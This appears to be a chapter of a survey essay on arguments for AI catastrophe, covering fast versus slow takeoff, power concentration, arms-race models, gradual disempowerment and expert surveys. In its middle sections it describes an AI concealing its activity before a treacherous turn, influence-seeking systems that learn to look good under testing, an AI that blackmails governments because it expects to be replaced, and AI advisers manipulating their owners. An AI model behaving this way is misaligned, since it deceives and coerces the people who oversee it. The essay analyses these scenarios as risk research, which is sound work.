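In the introduction to a draft of the same chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) repeated a point from his other chapter in the book, on cognitive biases, that few people would destroy the world on purpose. He worried more that someone might do it by mistake, by pushing a button they were confident did something else. Later he compared a world of weaker AIs with civilization before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and those who didn't could do damage but couldn't cause a global catastrophe.

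He does consider a malicious person when he discusses drugs, implants and other ways of making people more intelligent. He asks how much damage an evil enhanced human could do, and the first danger that comes to his mind is that such a person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. Even here, the main danger is that the evil person might start an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky was surely right that few people want to end the world. This is a good reason to rank doomsday cults below careless engineers as a threat, although if one in a million people wanted to end the world, there would be about 8,000 of them. But the rarity of this wish has no bearing on power concentration, because plenty of people would like to rule a country or the world, and they would want it intact.

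Weaker systems can also do harm. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger divide the dangers by how powerful the AI is and conclude that a different type of catastrophe dominates at each level. An AI far short of superintelligence could help someone design a disease, or read every message in a country and pick out the people likely to organize a protest.

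A would-be dictator also has an easier task than an AI trying to take over the world. A president who wants to stay in office forever has to defeat only the courts, the opposition and perhaps part of the army, rather than every other power on Earth. Recent work on AI-enabled coups starts from this difference.

A fast takeoff would make misuse and power concentration less important. If useful AI becomes superintelligent within days, people have hardly any time to misuse the systems in between. If the transition takes ten years, people have time to use those systems to spread a disease or stage a coup, and some of the damage could be permanent before any system becomes superintelligent.

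### Whose values the machine would serve

Yudkowsky considered what would happen if the programmers had the wrong values. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he wrote that a perfect friendly AI would do the right thing even if one programmer were mistaken about what that was, and that a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them were.

His example was a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favor the right and the Sinisters the left, but both ultimately want fewer accidents. An AI meant to reduce accidents doesn't need to join either party, because it can find out which side is safer. His 2008 chapter used communism to make a similar point. Many of its early supporters sincerely expected it to make people happier. An AI programmed to make people happy could abandon communism when it failed, but one programmed to carry out communism would continue.

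*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) turns this idea into a proposal. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to apply the same reasoning to humanity, working out what we would want if we had more knowledge, could think faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer maturing in each other's company.

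The AI would act where these improved wishes agree. Yudkowsky did not mean a simple majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. He initially wanted the AI to require more agreement for making something happen than for preventing it, but by the end of the essay he thought even this rule might be too rigid. He saw CEV as a starting procedure that could shut itself down or replace itself with whatever people would want instead.

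Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. His aims included not hijacking the destiny of humankind and not giving people a motive to fight over how the AI starts out. He imagined a man named Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world, and thought nobody else would advise a programmer to obey Dennis. He asked his readers for a general rule that didn't mention their own names.

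He then returned to the al-Qaeda programmers, supposing that they are skilled enough to solve alignment and humble enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask themselves what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't do it. The best they can do is advise him to use the judgment he would have if he were wiser, and to include the whole world. If that is good advice for him, they should take it too.

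Coherent extrapolated volition is a real attempt to deal with power concentration, and it would help if people adopted it. The encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition* notes that limiting the programmers' influence also reduces the incentive to build superintelligence first. Projects have less reason to race if they would all produce roughly the same future.

But the argument persuades only people who already want to be fair. Yudkowsky wrote, "Suppose we filter out all the AI projects run by Dennises," and then asked whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight about, but filtering out the Dennises is the hard part. CEV gives other people no way to stop Dennis, and he has no reason to give up the planet just because he lost an argument about impartial advice.

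Even fair-minded programmers would keep some power. They would have to choose how the AI extrapolates people's wishes, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting points might lead to different futures. He also considered a "Last Judge," a single person who would look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no, and who would therefore hold a veto over humanity's future.

It is also doubtful that anyone could build CEV. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says CEV's main problems are the difficulty of the task and the possibility that human values don't converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. An AI that does what its owner asks is probably easier to build and certainly easier to sell. If alignment research only partly succeeds, it will probably produce an AI that obeys its owner, which is what Dennis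 needs.

### If alignment works

A government with an obedient superintelligence could hold a decisive strategic advantage, just as a machine acting for itself could. If the takeoff is fast, a parliament has no time to react to the president. If one project gets far ahead of all the others, no rival can restrain its owner. And if machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, the owner doesn't need people who might refuse an order. So the assumptions that made misaligned AI so frightening also make power concentration more frightening once somebody solves alignment.

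The ranking also depends on the premise that misalignment is the default and is hard to fix, which the founders did argue for. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains how Bostrom built the case from two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a mind as intelligent as Einstein's could want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. Together they imply that a superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal could be a dangerous competitor. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong of an AI that is told to keep people safe and happy and puts them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

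These claims show that catastrophe is possible and that engineers can't count on intelligence to produce kindness, but they don't show how likely catastrophe is. Orthogonality implies that a genius whose goal is to count grass could exist, but it doesn't establish how often a given training method would produce one.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let p be the probability that the first superintelligence is misaligned and takes over. Let q be the probability that, if it is aligned with the people who control it, they use it to seize permanent power. The chance that one of these disasters happens is

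p + (1 − p)q

The table uses 30 percent for q, purely as an illustration, and treats the two disasters as equally bad. The last two columns show how many percentage points the total risk falls when p or q falls by one point.

| Chance of misalignment (p) | Chance of seizure by people | Gain from lowering p | Gain from lowering q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
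| 20% | 24% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 28.5% | 0.7 | 0.95 |

Someone who thinks misalignment is 90 percent likely has good reason to leave tyranny for later, because lowering p by a point is worth seven times as much as lowering q by a point. At 20 percent, lowering q is worth more. Lowering p by a point always gains less than a full point, because tyranny follows in some of the cases where misalignment is avoided. The figures leave out how hard it is to lower each probability, which could easily matter more than anything in the table.

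The singleton assumption also affects q. An owner with several equally advanced rivals would find it harder to seize the world than an owner with none. People who accept the founders' picture of a fast takeoff with one winner, but are more optimistic than the founders about alignment, therefore have the most reason to worry about power concentration.

### Rivals as a cause of accidents

The founders and their colleagues did write about conflict between human groups, as in Carl Shulman's *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009). In a 2010 summary, Yudkowsky and his co-authors cited that paper when they warned about an arms race, and they listed international cooperation and better institutions among the topics they hoped to start researching. Their worry about the race was that haste would produce an unsafe AI.

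Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman formalized this in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's own safe victory is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

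Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing a little less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will therefore cut corners and overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can't afford to be any more careful than that, so the probability of disaster is

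1 − Δ/e

or zero if Δ is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2, the risk is 80 percent if each team regards the other's victory as a disaster (e = 1). It is 50 percent at e = 0.4, and zero at e = 0.2. A larger lead makes the world safer because the leader can afford to slow down.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

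Information can also increase the danger, which surprised the authors. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the average risk rises from 50 to about 67 percent, because teams that know they are almost level drop nearly all their precautions. The risk is lower when skill counts for more than haste. With two teams and μ = 4, it is zero when nobody knows the capabilities and about 23 percent when everybody does.

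The model gives a clear reason to reduce hostility between AI projects. It also shows how power concentration could matter a great deal to these authors without counting as a danger in itself. Fear of tyranny enters the model only as a reason for teams to be careless. The game ends once the winner's AI works safely, and that counts as a success whoever owns the AI. Suppose e is 1 because one team expects the other to enslave everybody. If the other team wins safely and does exactly that, the outcome still counts as a success.

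In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the race model and agreed that cooperation would reduce haste and let projects share ideas about control. He also wanted cooperation because it would make violent conflict less likely and spread the benefits more fairly. He argued that everyone should have a share if a project succeeds, because everyone bears the risk that it might destroy the world.

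Bostrom proposed a "common good principle," under which people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve widely shared ideals. A company could adopt it early by promising to give away any profits above a level such as a trillion dollars a year. Companies might agree because the promise costs almost nothing while such profits are hypothetical.

Brundage thought the principle was worthy but complained that Bostrom offered few concrete ways to act on it. For example, Bostrom didn't explain how to get competing AI companies to invest in one another. Bostrom's own premises create a more basic difficulty, because a company with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise and no court could enforce it. To restrain such a company, other people would need some power over it before it gained that advantage, such as a government's control of its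 computers or its staff's ability to refuse to run the system.

### Hanson on villains

Near the end of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson posted "The Bad Guy Bias." He drew on psychological research suggesting that people take a tragedy more seriously when someone caused it on purpose. Terrorism gets far more attention than car accidents, which kill many more people. He suspected that the same bias makes us worry too much about evil intentions when we think about the future, and too little about disasters nobody intended.

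Hanson rejected Yudkowsky's forecast of a local takeoff, but both gave a psychological reason to be suspicious of anyone who finds terrorists more interesting than accidents. Yudkowsky had complained in 2004 that people prefer to argue about politics because their minds evolved for life in small tribes, where such arguments made a difference.

The bias is probably real, but it is only a reason to check the numbers. For AI in 2008 there were no numbers to check, and people who know they have a bias can overcorrect for it.

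Concentrated power can be dangerous even when the ruler means well. Mao intended the Great Leap Forward to make China rich, but tens of millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961. Officials were afraid to report the failed harvests, and nobody could overrule him. A well-meaning person with an obedient superintelligence could make mistakes on a much larger scale, with even less chance of correction. People who care mainly about unintended catastrophes therefore have reason to worry about unchecked rulers too.

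### Ignored, unlikely or less useful to work on

The founders wrote about human misuse, although people sometimes claim they ignored it. Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list of extinction risks and described rule by the owners of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky designed CEV partly to stop programmers from imposing their wishes on everyone else.

Yudkowsky thought one kind of misuse was less likely than an accident: he said that well-meaning researchers would probably build a dangerous AI before terrorists did. He gave no similar estimate for a company or government that keeps control of its AI and uses it to rule. Bostrom did not show that this was unlikely either, and in 2002 he had given a substantial probability to the group of outcomes that includes it.

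The best-supported reading is that early writers on AI risk thought misuse was less useful to work on. Yudkowsky accepted that successful revolutionaries can become tyrants. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he wrote that most successful revolutions go on to fail at "being nice," and that failing at this last stage is as fatal as failing at the first. He objected to working on the last stage before the earlier ones were solved, and he thought talk of terrorists gave people an excuse to return to politics.

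For a very small institute, that was a defensible choice. In 2010 its staff admitted that they were too few to do all the necessary research themselves, and hardly anyone else was working on alignment. They could make some progress on the theory of stable goals, but they had almost no influence over governments or armies. These were reasons for one group to specialize at the time. A government that can regulate AI companies has no such reason to put off the question of who will be in control, and neither does a company about to decide who may give orders to its most powerful system.

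## Arguments for catastrophe that drop one or both assumptions

By 2019, people working on AI risk gave several quite different reasons for doing so, some of which did not involve a fast takeoff or a single winner. Tom Adamczewski, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, tried to sort out these reasons in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). He found that *Superintelligence* combined a focus on alignment, the assumption that superintelligence would probably arrive through a discontinuity, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely.

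He thought the conclusion depended heavily on the discontinuity. Without a jump, it is hard to see how one system would get far enough ahead of the others to dominate them. Developers could also learn about alignment by trial and error, and the first AIs that tried to deceive people would probably do it badly and get caught. But very fast growth without a jump, as in Bostrom's numerical example, could have the same effects as a jump. So the book's argument depends on progress being too fast for anyone to react to, whether or not it is discontinuous.

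Christiano and Grace kept the focus on alignment but dropped the assumption of a discontinuity. Other writers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that slowly destroys what people value, none of which requires a failure of alignment. Adamczewski thought such dangers would rarely be existential. He also noted that the newer arguments were much less detailed than the old one, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated a given person. A person's motivating argument matters in practice because someone who funds alignment research only for fear of a sudden jump should reconsider if the jump turns out to be unlikely.

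One reader replied that many people who prepared for a discontinuity had always thought it improbable but bad enough to plan for, much as people insure a house they don't expect to burn down. The reader did not know how many people reasoned this way, but if many did, evidence against a discontinuity should have moved them less than Adamczewski supposed. But although a 10 percent chance of a sudden takeover can easily justify a few research institutes, it gives no reason to neglect the scenarios that make up the other 90 percent.

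Another reader suspected that the community's membership had changed more than its members' opinions. Some people outside the community already feared in 2010 that bad people would use AI, and by 2019 more of them belonged to it.

### A slow takeoff that is still quick

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, had moved away from the fast-takeoff view before *Superintelligence* appeared. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, mostly written in 2014, he says he had long leaned toward Yudkowsky's view out of respect, without examining it closely. Then a friend pointed out that humanlike minds need a great deal of computing power, so progress would probably be slow and spread across society.

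Tomasik was impressed by J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI trying to outgrow the whole world economy would do better to specialize and sell its services. He noticed that an AI could also gain power this way, by becoming software that millions of people want to install and then using its position to take over. Even a system with human-level intelligence might seize control of vital infrastructure if it could copy itself across the internet. Tomasik found this more plausible than rapid self-improvement. He still expected a singleton in the long run, partly because a machine ruler could reprogram its subordinates to be loyal, making rebellion unlikely.

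Christiano gave the slow view its standard definition in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds." In a shorter accompanying post, "Arguments about fast takeoff," he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year interval before it doubled over any one-year interval. AI Impacts compares this test with Bostrom's three speeds, which define "slow" very differently. World output now grows at around 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, roughly three times the pace of the best postwar years. Christiano's slow takeoff would last a few years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

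Christiano relied mainly on the fact that people build AI to be useful. Because developers look for useful gains at every step, he expected that before anyone builds a system that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms much of it. He thought his disagreement with the fast view was mostly about the period before the more capable system arrives. Yudkowsky's favorite precedent for a fast takeoff was the small change in the brain that separates humans from chimpanzees. A large gain could appear there without warning because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology.

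The test works only if the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, because almost any growing economy passes if the two may overlap. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises the more serious objection that AI might improve steadily for years while it remains a tiny part of the economy, and may be close to taking over by the time it shows up in total output.

Suppose everything except AI grows at 3 percent a year. If AI output triples every year, the economy completes a four-year doubling before it first doubles within a single year, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the one-year doubling comes first, and the takeoff counts as fast. AI grows smoothly in both cases. In the second, it accounts for about a third of the economy when the one-year doubling begins. With tenfold annual growth, it accounts for only 11 percent. World output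 is therefore a poor warning signal, although it does measure how much the world has changed.

Christiano did not think a slow takeoff was safe either. He expected the danger to become obvious, but he thought policymakers would have only a few years to respond. One reader pointed out that a slow takeoff might be harder in one respect, because aligned AIs may have to compete with misaligned ones that companies have already deployed, whereas in a fast takeoff the first aligned AI has to outdo only humans. Whatever makes an AI safe may also make it less competitive.

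### Yudkowsky's answer

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section on a chat server, and then the two argued directly. Yudkowsky thought that economic output depends mostly on what regulators allow. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely help. He expected the world economy to keep growing around 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

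He also denied that gradual improvements have gradual effects. He again used the example of a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change decides whether the reaction dies out or grows. He added that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

His example about deception bears most directly on the founding argument. An AI that can hide 95 percent of its activity from its operators has good reason to behave, because they would notice the rest, but an AI that is sure it can hide everything has a reason to strike. Its skill at hiding could improve gradually while its behavior changed suddenly, so Adamczewski probably overstated how much the treacherous turn depends on a discontinuity. Yudkowsky thought earlier, clumsier attempts would not save people, because operators might be pleased that an AI had learned to avoid alarming them.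 If they were alarmed, he thought, they would fail to fix the problem and somebody else would go ahead.

Christiano wanted to measure how fast the whole field of AI research moves, including people, machines and every bottleneck. At some point AI will make the field twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He expected AI's impact to take about a year to double when AI contributes as much as human researchers. For a takeoff of weeks, AI would have to be improving tremendously fast before it caught up with them, and he could not see why catching up would take so long.

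They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players. Yudkowsky saw it as a break in the trend. Christiano thought that such leaps happen when a large laboratory takes up a problem that individual programmers have been working on with small budgets. He expected that companies investing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars would already have made most of the easy improvements. He did allow for one route to a sudden takeoff: if people refused to use AI in AI research for a long time and then changed their minds, much progress might come at once.

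Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted extraordinary events at the very end and nothing unusual beforehand. Yudkowsky complained that the early part of Christiano's forecast could come true in many ways that didn't make the later part any more likely. Christiano's complaint is more damaging, because there can be little evidence for a forecast that differs from its rivals only in the last few days until those days arrive. Christiano had at least made a checkable prediction that coding assistants would go from bad to slightly less bad and would greatly speed up programming well before any catastrophe.

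### Dominance without a sudden takeoff

Kaj Sotala, a researcher who had earlier worked with the Singularity Institute, questioned whether an AI needs a decisive strategic advantage to cause a catastrophe. In a 2018 chapter called "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk," he defined a major strategic advantage as enough technology and other resources to pose a catastrophic risk to society, for example by killing ten million people. An AI in this position could not yet defeat everyone else, but it might blackmail governments or damage civilization until it could. Whether it would try depends on its alternatives, so an AI that expects its owners to replace it next month may accept poor odds.

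Sotala's title uses the word "disjunctive" because any one of the routes he lists would be enough for catastrophe. Each added route raises the total probability, whereas the founding argument becomes less probable with every step it requires. Five independent routes with a 5 percent chance each would give a total of about 23 percent. But Sotala's routes are not independent, since they all require a capable AI with goals that people would reject. If alignment turns out to be easy, they all become unlikely.

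Kokotajlo kept the assumption of a single winner but dropped the assumption of a sudden takeoff. In 2019 he argued that a lead of a given number of years gives a bigger advantage when technology advances faster. If technology advances ten times as fast as before, a project three years ahead has the equivalent of a thirty-year lead at the old pace, and an army whose technology is thirty years ahead usually wins.

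Kokotajlo later found a serious flaw in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The leader probably makes only a small share of the discoveries it uses. For example, it might make 10 percent of them itself and take the other 90 percent from public sources that its rivals can also read. He compared the projects to two cars with a strong wind behind both. The distance between them grows a little, but the second car needs much less time to cover it.

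Suppose each project gains one unit of progress a year and the leader is three years ahead. Progress then becomes ten times faster. The leader now gains ten units a year, while the follower gains only the nine that are public. At first, the follower needs four months to cover the leader's three units. Three years later the gap is six units, which the follower could cover in eight months. The leader's technological advantage has doubled, but it equals six years of progress at the old rate, far short of the original thirty.

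A leader could still win if it stopped publishing, bought up its suppliers or used its six units on the right weapon. So Kokotajlo's conclusion is still possible, but it now depends more on secrecy than on speed. It doesn't depend on misalignment, because a government with an obedient AI could benefit from the same lead.

### Failure without a winner

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described what he expected to go wrong. He replaced what he called a stereotype, an AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage, with two stories about a world full of AI systems.

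The first begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error helps much less if you want to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because you can't quickly measure whether you succeeded. Machine learning makes easily measured goals far easier to achieve. A police department could use it to reduce reported crime, partly by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. Investors could own more and more on paper while their AI advisers manipulated them into believing that their money had the effects they wanted.

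When a measure fails to capture what people want, they can notice today and improve it. Christiano thought this would work for a while, until the systems became too complicated to reason about and people had to choose the corrections by trial and error too. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Most people might never agree that things had gone wrong, since many of them really would be getting richer.

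In the second story, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They perform well in training because doing what the trainers want is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behavior may then select for systems that are skilled at appearing good. Christiano said he did not know how often this would happen, though he thought it very plausible by default. The systems are useful for years. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes a few of them to fail, others fail in response, and people cannot recover. No AI has to plan the crisis or lead the others. People might also lose control quietly, with generals finding one day that the automated army ignores their orders.

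A fast takeoff would restore much of the earlier scenario, because companies would have less time to deploy AI widely and the same problems would arise inside one laboratory. Christiano's stories depend on alignment failing, but they could happen at more than one takeoff speed.

An obvious objection is that people would correct misaligned systems while the systems were still weak. Readers of Adamczewski's essay gave two answers. One is that a flaw may be easy to see but hard to fix, and a system with a known flaw may still be useful enough to sell. The other is that accidents may get worse for decades while countries argue about what they mean, with some banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems will be easier to align. Both answers are plausible, but they rely on claims about politics and markets that the founders hardly needed, because in their scenario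 nobody had time to react.

In his 2019 report "Reframing Superintelligence," Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that advanced AI could take the form of comprehensive AI services instead of a single powerful agent. These services would be a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating, designing circuits or testing software. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, including developing new services. AI would then speed up AI research without any system that rewrites itself or has plans for the world.

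Drexler's account is mainly a reason to doubt the founding argument, but it still allows for a lot of harm. Services do what their users ask, so a regime could use them to improve its surveillance and a terrorist group could use them to design a better pathogen. The account's weak point is that customers may prefer agents to separate services. A company may find it cheaper to give one system broad authority over its supply chain than to supervise fifty services. A large enough collection of connected services, left unsupervised, might also behave much like an agent even if nobody designed it as one.

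Andrew Critch and David Krueger developed the many-system problem further in ARCHES, a 2020 research agenda. They called an AI technology prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and humanity could not stop it. Such a technology need not be generally intelligent and may consist of many systems. They also classified situations by whether they involve one or many human stakeholders and one or many AIs. Most alignment research studied the simplest case, in which one AI serves one person. Solving that case would help each company control its own systems, but we still would not know what happens when thousands of companies' systems interact.

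Critch illustrated the problem in 2021 with a story about companies that replace their managers with AI. The companies trade mostly with each other and grow very quickly. Each serves its owners reasonably well at first, but together they use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as clean water and farmland. The harm resembles ordinary pollution, for which governments have remedies, so the story ends in extinction only if governments fail to act until the companies are too powerful or too useful to restrain.

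### Losing control a little at a time

Two further arguments don't require any one party to gain control or any AI to turn against humans. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh labels the conventional kind of risk "decisive". The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, writes that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be a decisive moment. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" kind, in which many smaller harms build up until society passes a critical threshold. Researchers usually classify these harms as ethical or social, and they include manipulation, surveillance, loss of trust and economic disruption. Together they leave society so fragile that a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

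The argument connects two groups of researchers who often saw their subjects as competing. It is hard to assess because it depends on the harms reinforcing each other faster than people repair them, and societies have recovered from combinations of war, depression and propaganda. Kasirzadeh shows that a collapse by accumulation is possible, but its probability depends on how strongly the harms reinforce each other, which nobody has measured.

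Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer a more definite mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of American economic output, and around 60 percent of output goes to paying for labor. A company must attract workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Votes and boycotts also help keep these systems serving people, but much of the reason they do so is this dependence, which we hardly notice because it has always been there.

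Suppose AI does most jobs better and more cheaply. People could then lose influence through a series of decisions that may each be sensible for whoever makes them. Companies that insist on human managers lose business to companies that don't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes replacing them still more attractive. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion, so people can't easily use politics to protect their place in the economy.

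Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people might stay rich for a long time but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't meet their basic needs. Either could happen without any AI disobeying anyone. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent disempowerment, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing what alignment would not.

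The weakest step is the claim that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need. Oil states provide some support, since several can pay their armies without taxing their citizens and are undemocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one. Pensioners produce little, yet they keep their houses and vote in large numbers. Norway and the pensioners suggest that rights can outlast economic usefulness if people secure them first. They are imperfect precedents, though, because Norway still needs Norwegian workers and soldiers, and the people who enforce pensioners' rights expect to grow old themselves.

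*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both gradual scenarios and points out that both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario, because a society in which trust, security and the economy are failing may be unable to build chip factories and enormous data centers. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, the economy can thrive throughout, so progress is less likely to stop. But they still have to assume that no depression, war or popular revolt interrupts it for long.

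### From rivals to people

The table shows what each argument needs. "Misaligned AI" means that the systems themselves pursue goals their makers or owners would reject.

| Argument | Fast takeoff? | Single winner? | Misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding argument | Yes, or at least faster than rivals can respond | Yes | Yes |
| Tomasik on self-copying AI | No | No, though he expects a singleton eventually | Yes |
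| Sotala on major strategic advantage | No | No | Yes |
| Kokotajlo on slow takeoff | No | Yes | No |
| *What failure looks like*, first story | No | No | Yes, it pursues measurable substitutes |
| *What failure looks like*, second story | No | No | Yes, it seeks influence |
| Drexler on AI services | No | No | No, people cause most of the harm |
| Critch and Krueger | No | No | Not in each system taken alone |
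| *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, accumulative | No | No | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No | No |

The founding texts focus on a decisive strategic advantage, which depends on how far the leading AI is ahead of the next one. Most of the later arguments, including those of Christiano, Critch and Krueger, and Kulveit's group, are about how far AIs in general are ahead of people. Slow progress does nothing to close that gap, even though it keeps the leading AI close to its rivals.

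Suppose five companies build AI whose capability doubles every year, and each company is four months behind the one before it. The leader's AI is always about 1.26 times as capable as its nearest rival's, so by the reasoning of the founding texts, nobody is close to dominating the world. After ten years, though, every company's AI is about a thousand times as capable as it was at the start, while human abilities have hardly changed. If the AIs began at the human level, people are now in a very weak position, even though the leader's relative advantage over the other companies hasn't grown.

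In the founding argument, strong competitors are a safeguard because they can stop the leader. In the later arguments, competition is often what displaces people, because each company fears that the others will automate first. Keeping several AI companies roughly equal would therefore make a takeover by one of them less likely, but it might make gradual disempowerment more likely.

The new comparison needs a further premise, because AIs could be far more capable than people without acting against them. A thousand very capable systems might check each other and continue to serve their different owners. The arguments differ on what would turn the gap in ability into a loss of control. The founders' answer was simply that one misaligned system would use its power. Christiano relies instead on goals that fail in similar ways across many systems, and Kulveit and colleagues rely on institutions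 that no longer need people.

Comparing AIs with "people" also hides differences among people. If a government no longer needs its citizens, they may lose all their influence while the president gains a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues note that existing debate often concerns power passing to a small group of humans, and add that it could pass to the machines instead. The two outcomes could look alike early on, with most people losing jobs and bargaining power while a few owners still appear to be in charge.

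### What researchers believed

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers which of these stories they found most likely. Many of the researchers worked at leading organizations such as the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five replied, and the results came out in 2021.

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the survey with earlier ones. Between 2012 and 2014, for instance, Vincent Müller and Bostrom had found that people in the philosophy of AI and similar fields gave around a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and technical researchers around 7 percent. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked a different question. They told respondents to suppose that such a catastrophe had happened, and to estimate the probability of each explanation:

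- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in *Superintelligence*.
- Several AIs seek influence and then fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's second story.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, as in his first story.
- AI makes a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- People misuse AI intentionally, outside such a war.
- Something else happens.

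The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios, and 20 percent for "something else." Averages ranged from 15 to 25 percent. An even split across the six options would give each about 17 percent, so the founding scenario had become one candidate among several. But respondents differed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 89 percent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10 percent or less. Median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

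Misalignment remained the leading concern, and the median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI a combined 50 percent. This group had largely kept the founders' view that misalignment would be the problem, but had become much less committed to their view of how it would lead to catastrophe. War and misuse each received about as much probability as the single hostile AI, which fits poorly with treating human conflict as a minor issue.

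The survey doesn't measure how many respondents had abandoned the fast-takeoff assumption. Although 69 percent said they had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since entering the field, they may have done so only because they now thought another catastrophe would come first. The scenario also combines a fast takeoff, a single system and hostile goals, so a low estimate doesn't show which part someone doubted. And because respondents had to assume that a catastrophe had already occurred, someone who thought AI was almost certainly safe could give the same numbers as someone who expected disaster.

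The survey also has limits. Sixty of the 135 people surveyed did not reply, the options overlapped somewhat, and all the responses came more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of a different population, questioned 111 AI experts and found that many skilled machine-learning researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the two claims behind Bostrom's case. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. Field takes this to suggest that knowledge affects how people judge the risk, but it could instead be that people who aren't worried have little reason to read about it. Field also notes that data were still lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

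## What deep learning has shown about speed, leads and locality

The founders had to guess what kind of AI would succeed, and most of them did not have in mind very large neural networks trained on much of the internet. We can now compare their guesses with more than a decade of evidence from deep learning. But their central forecast was about AI that improves itself, and nearly all of this evidence comes from AI that people improve.

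### Insight and computing power

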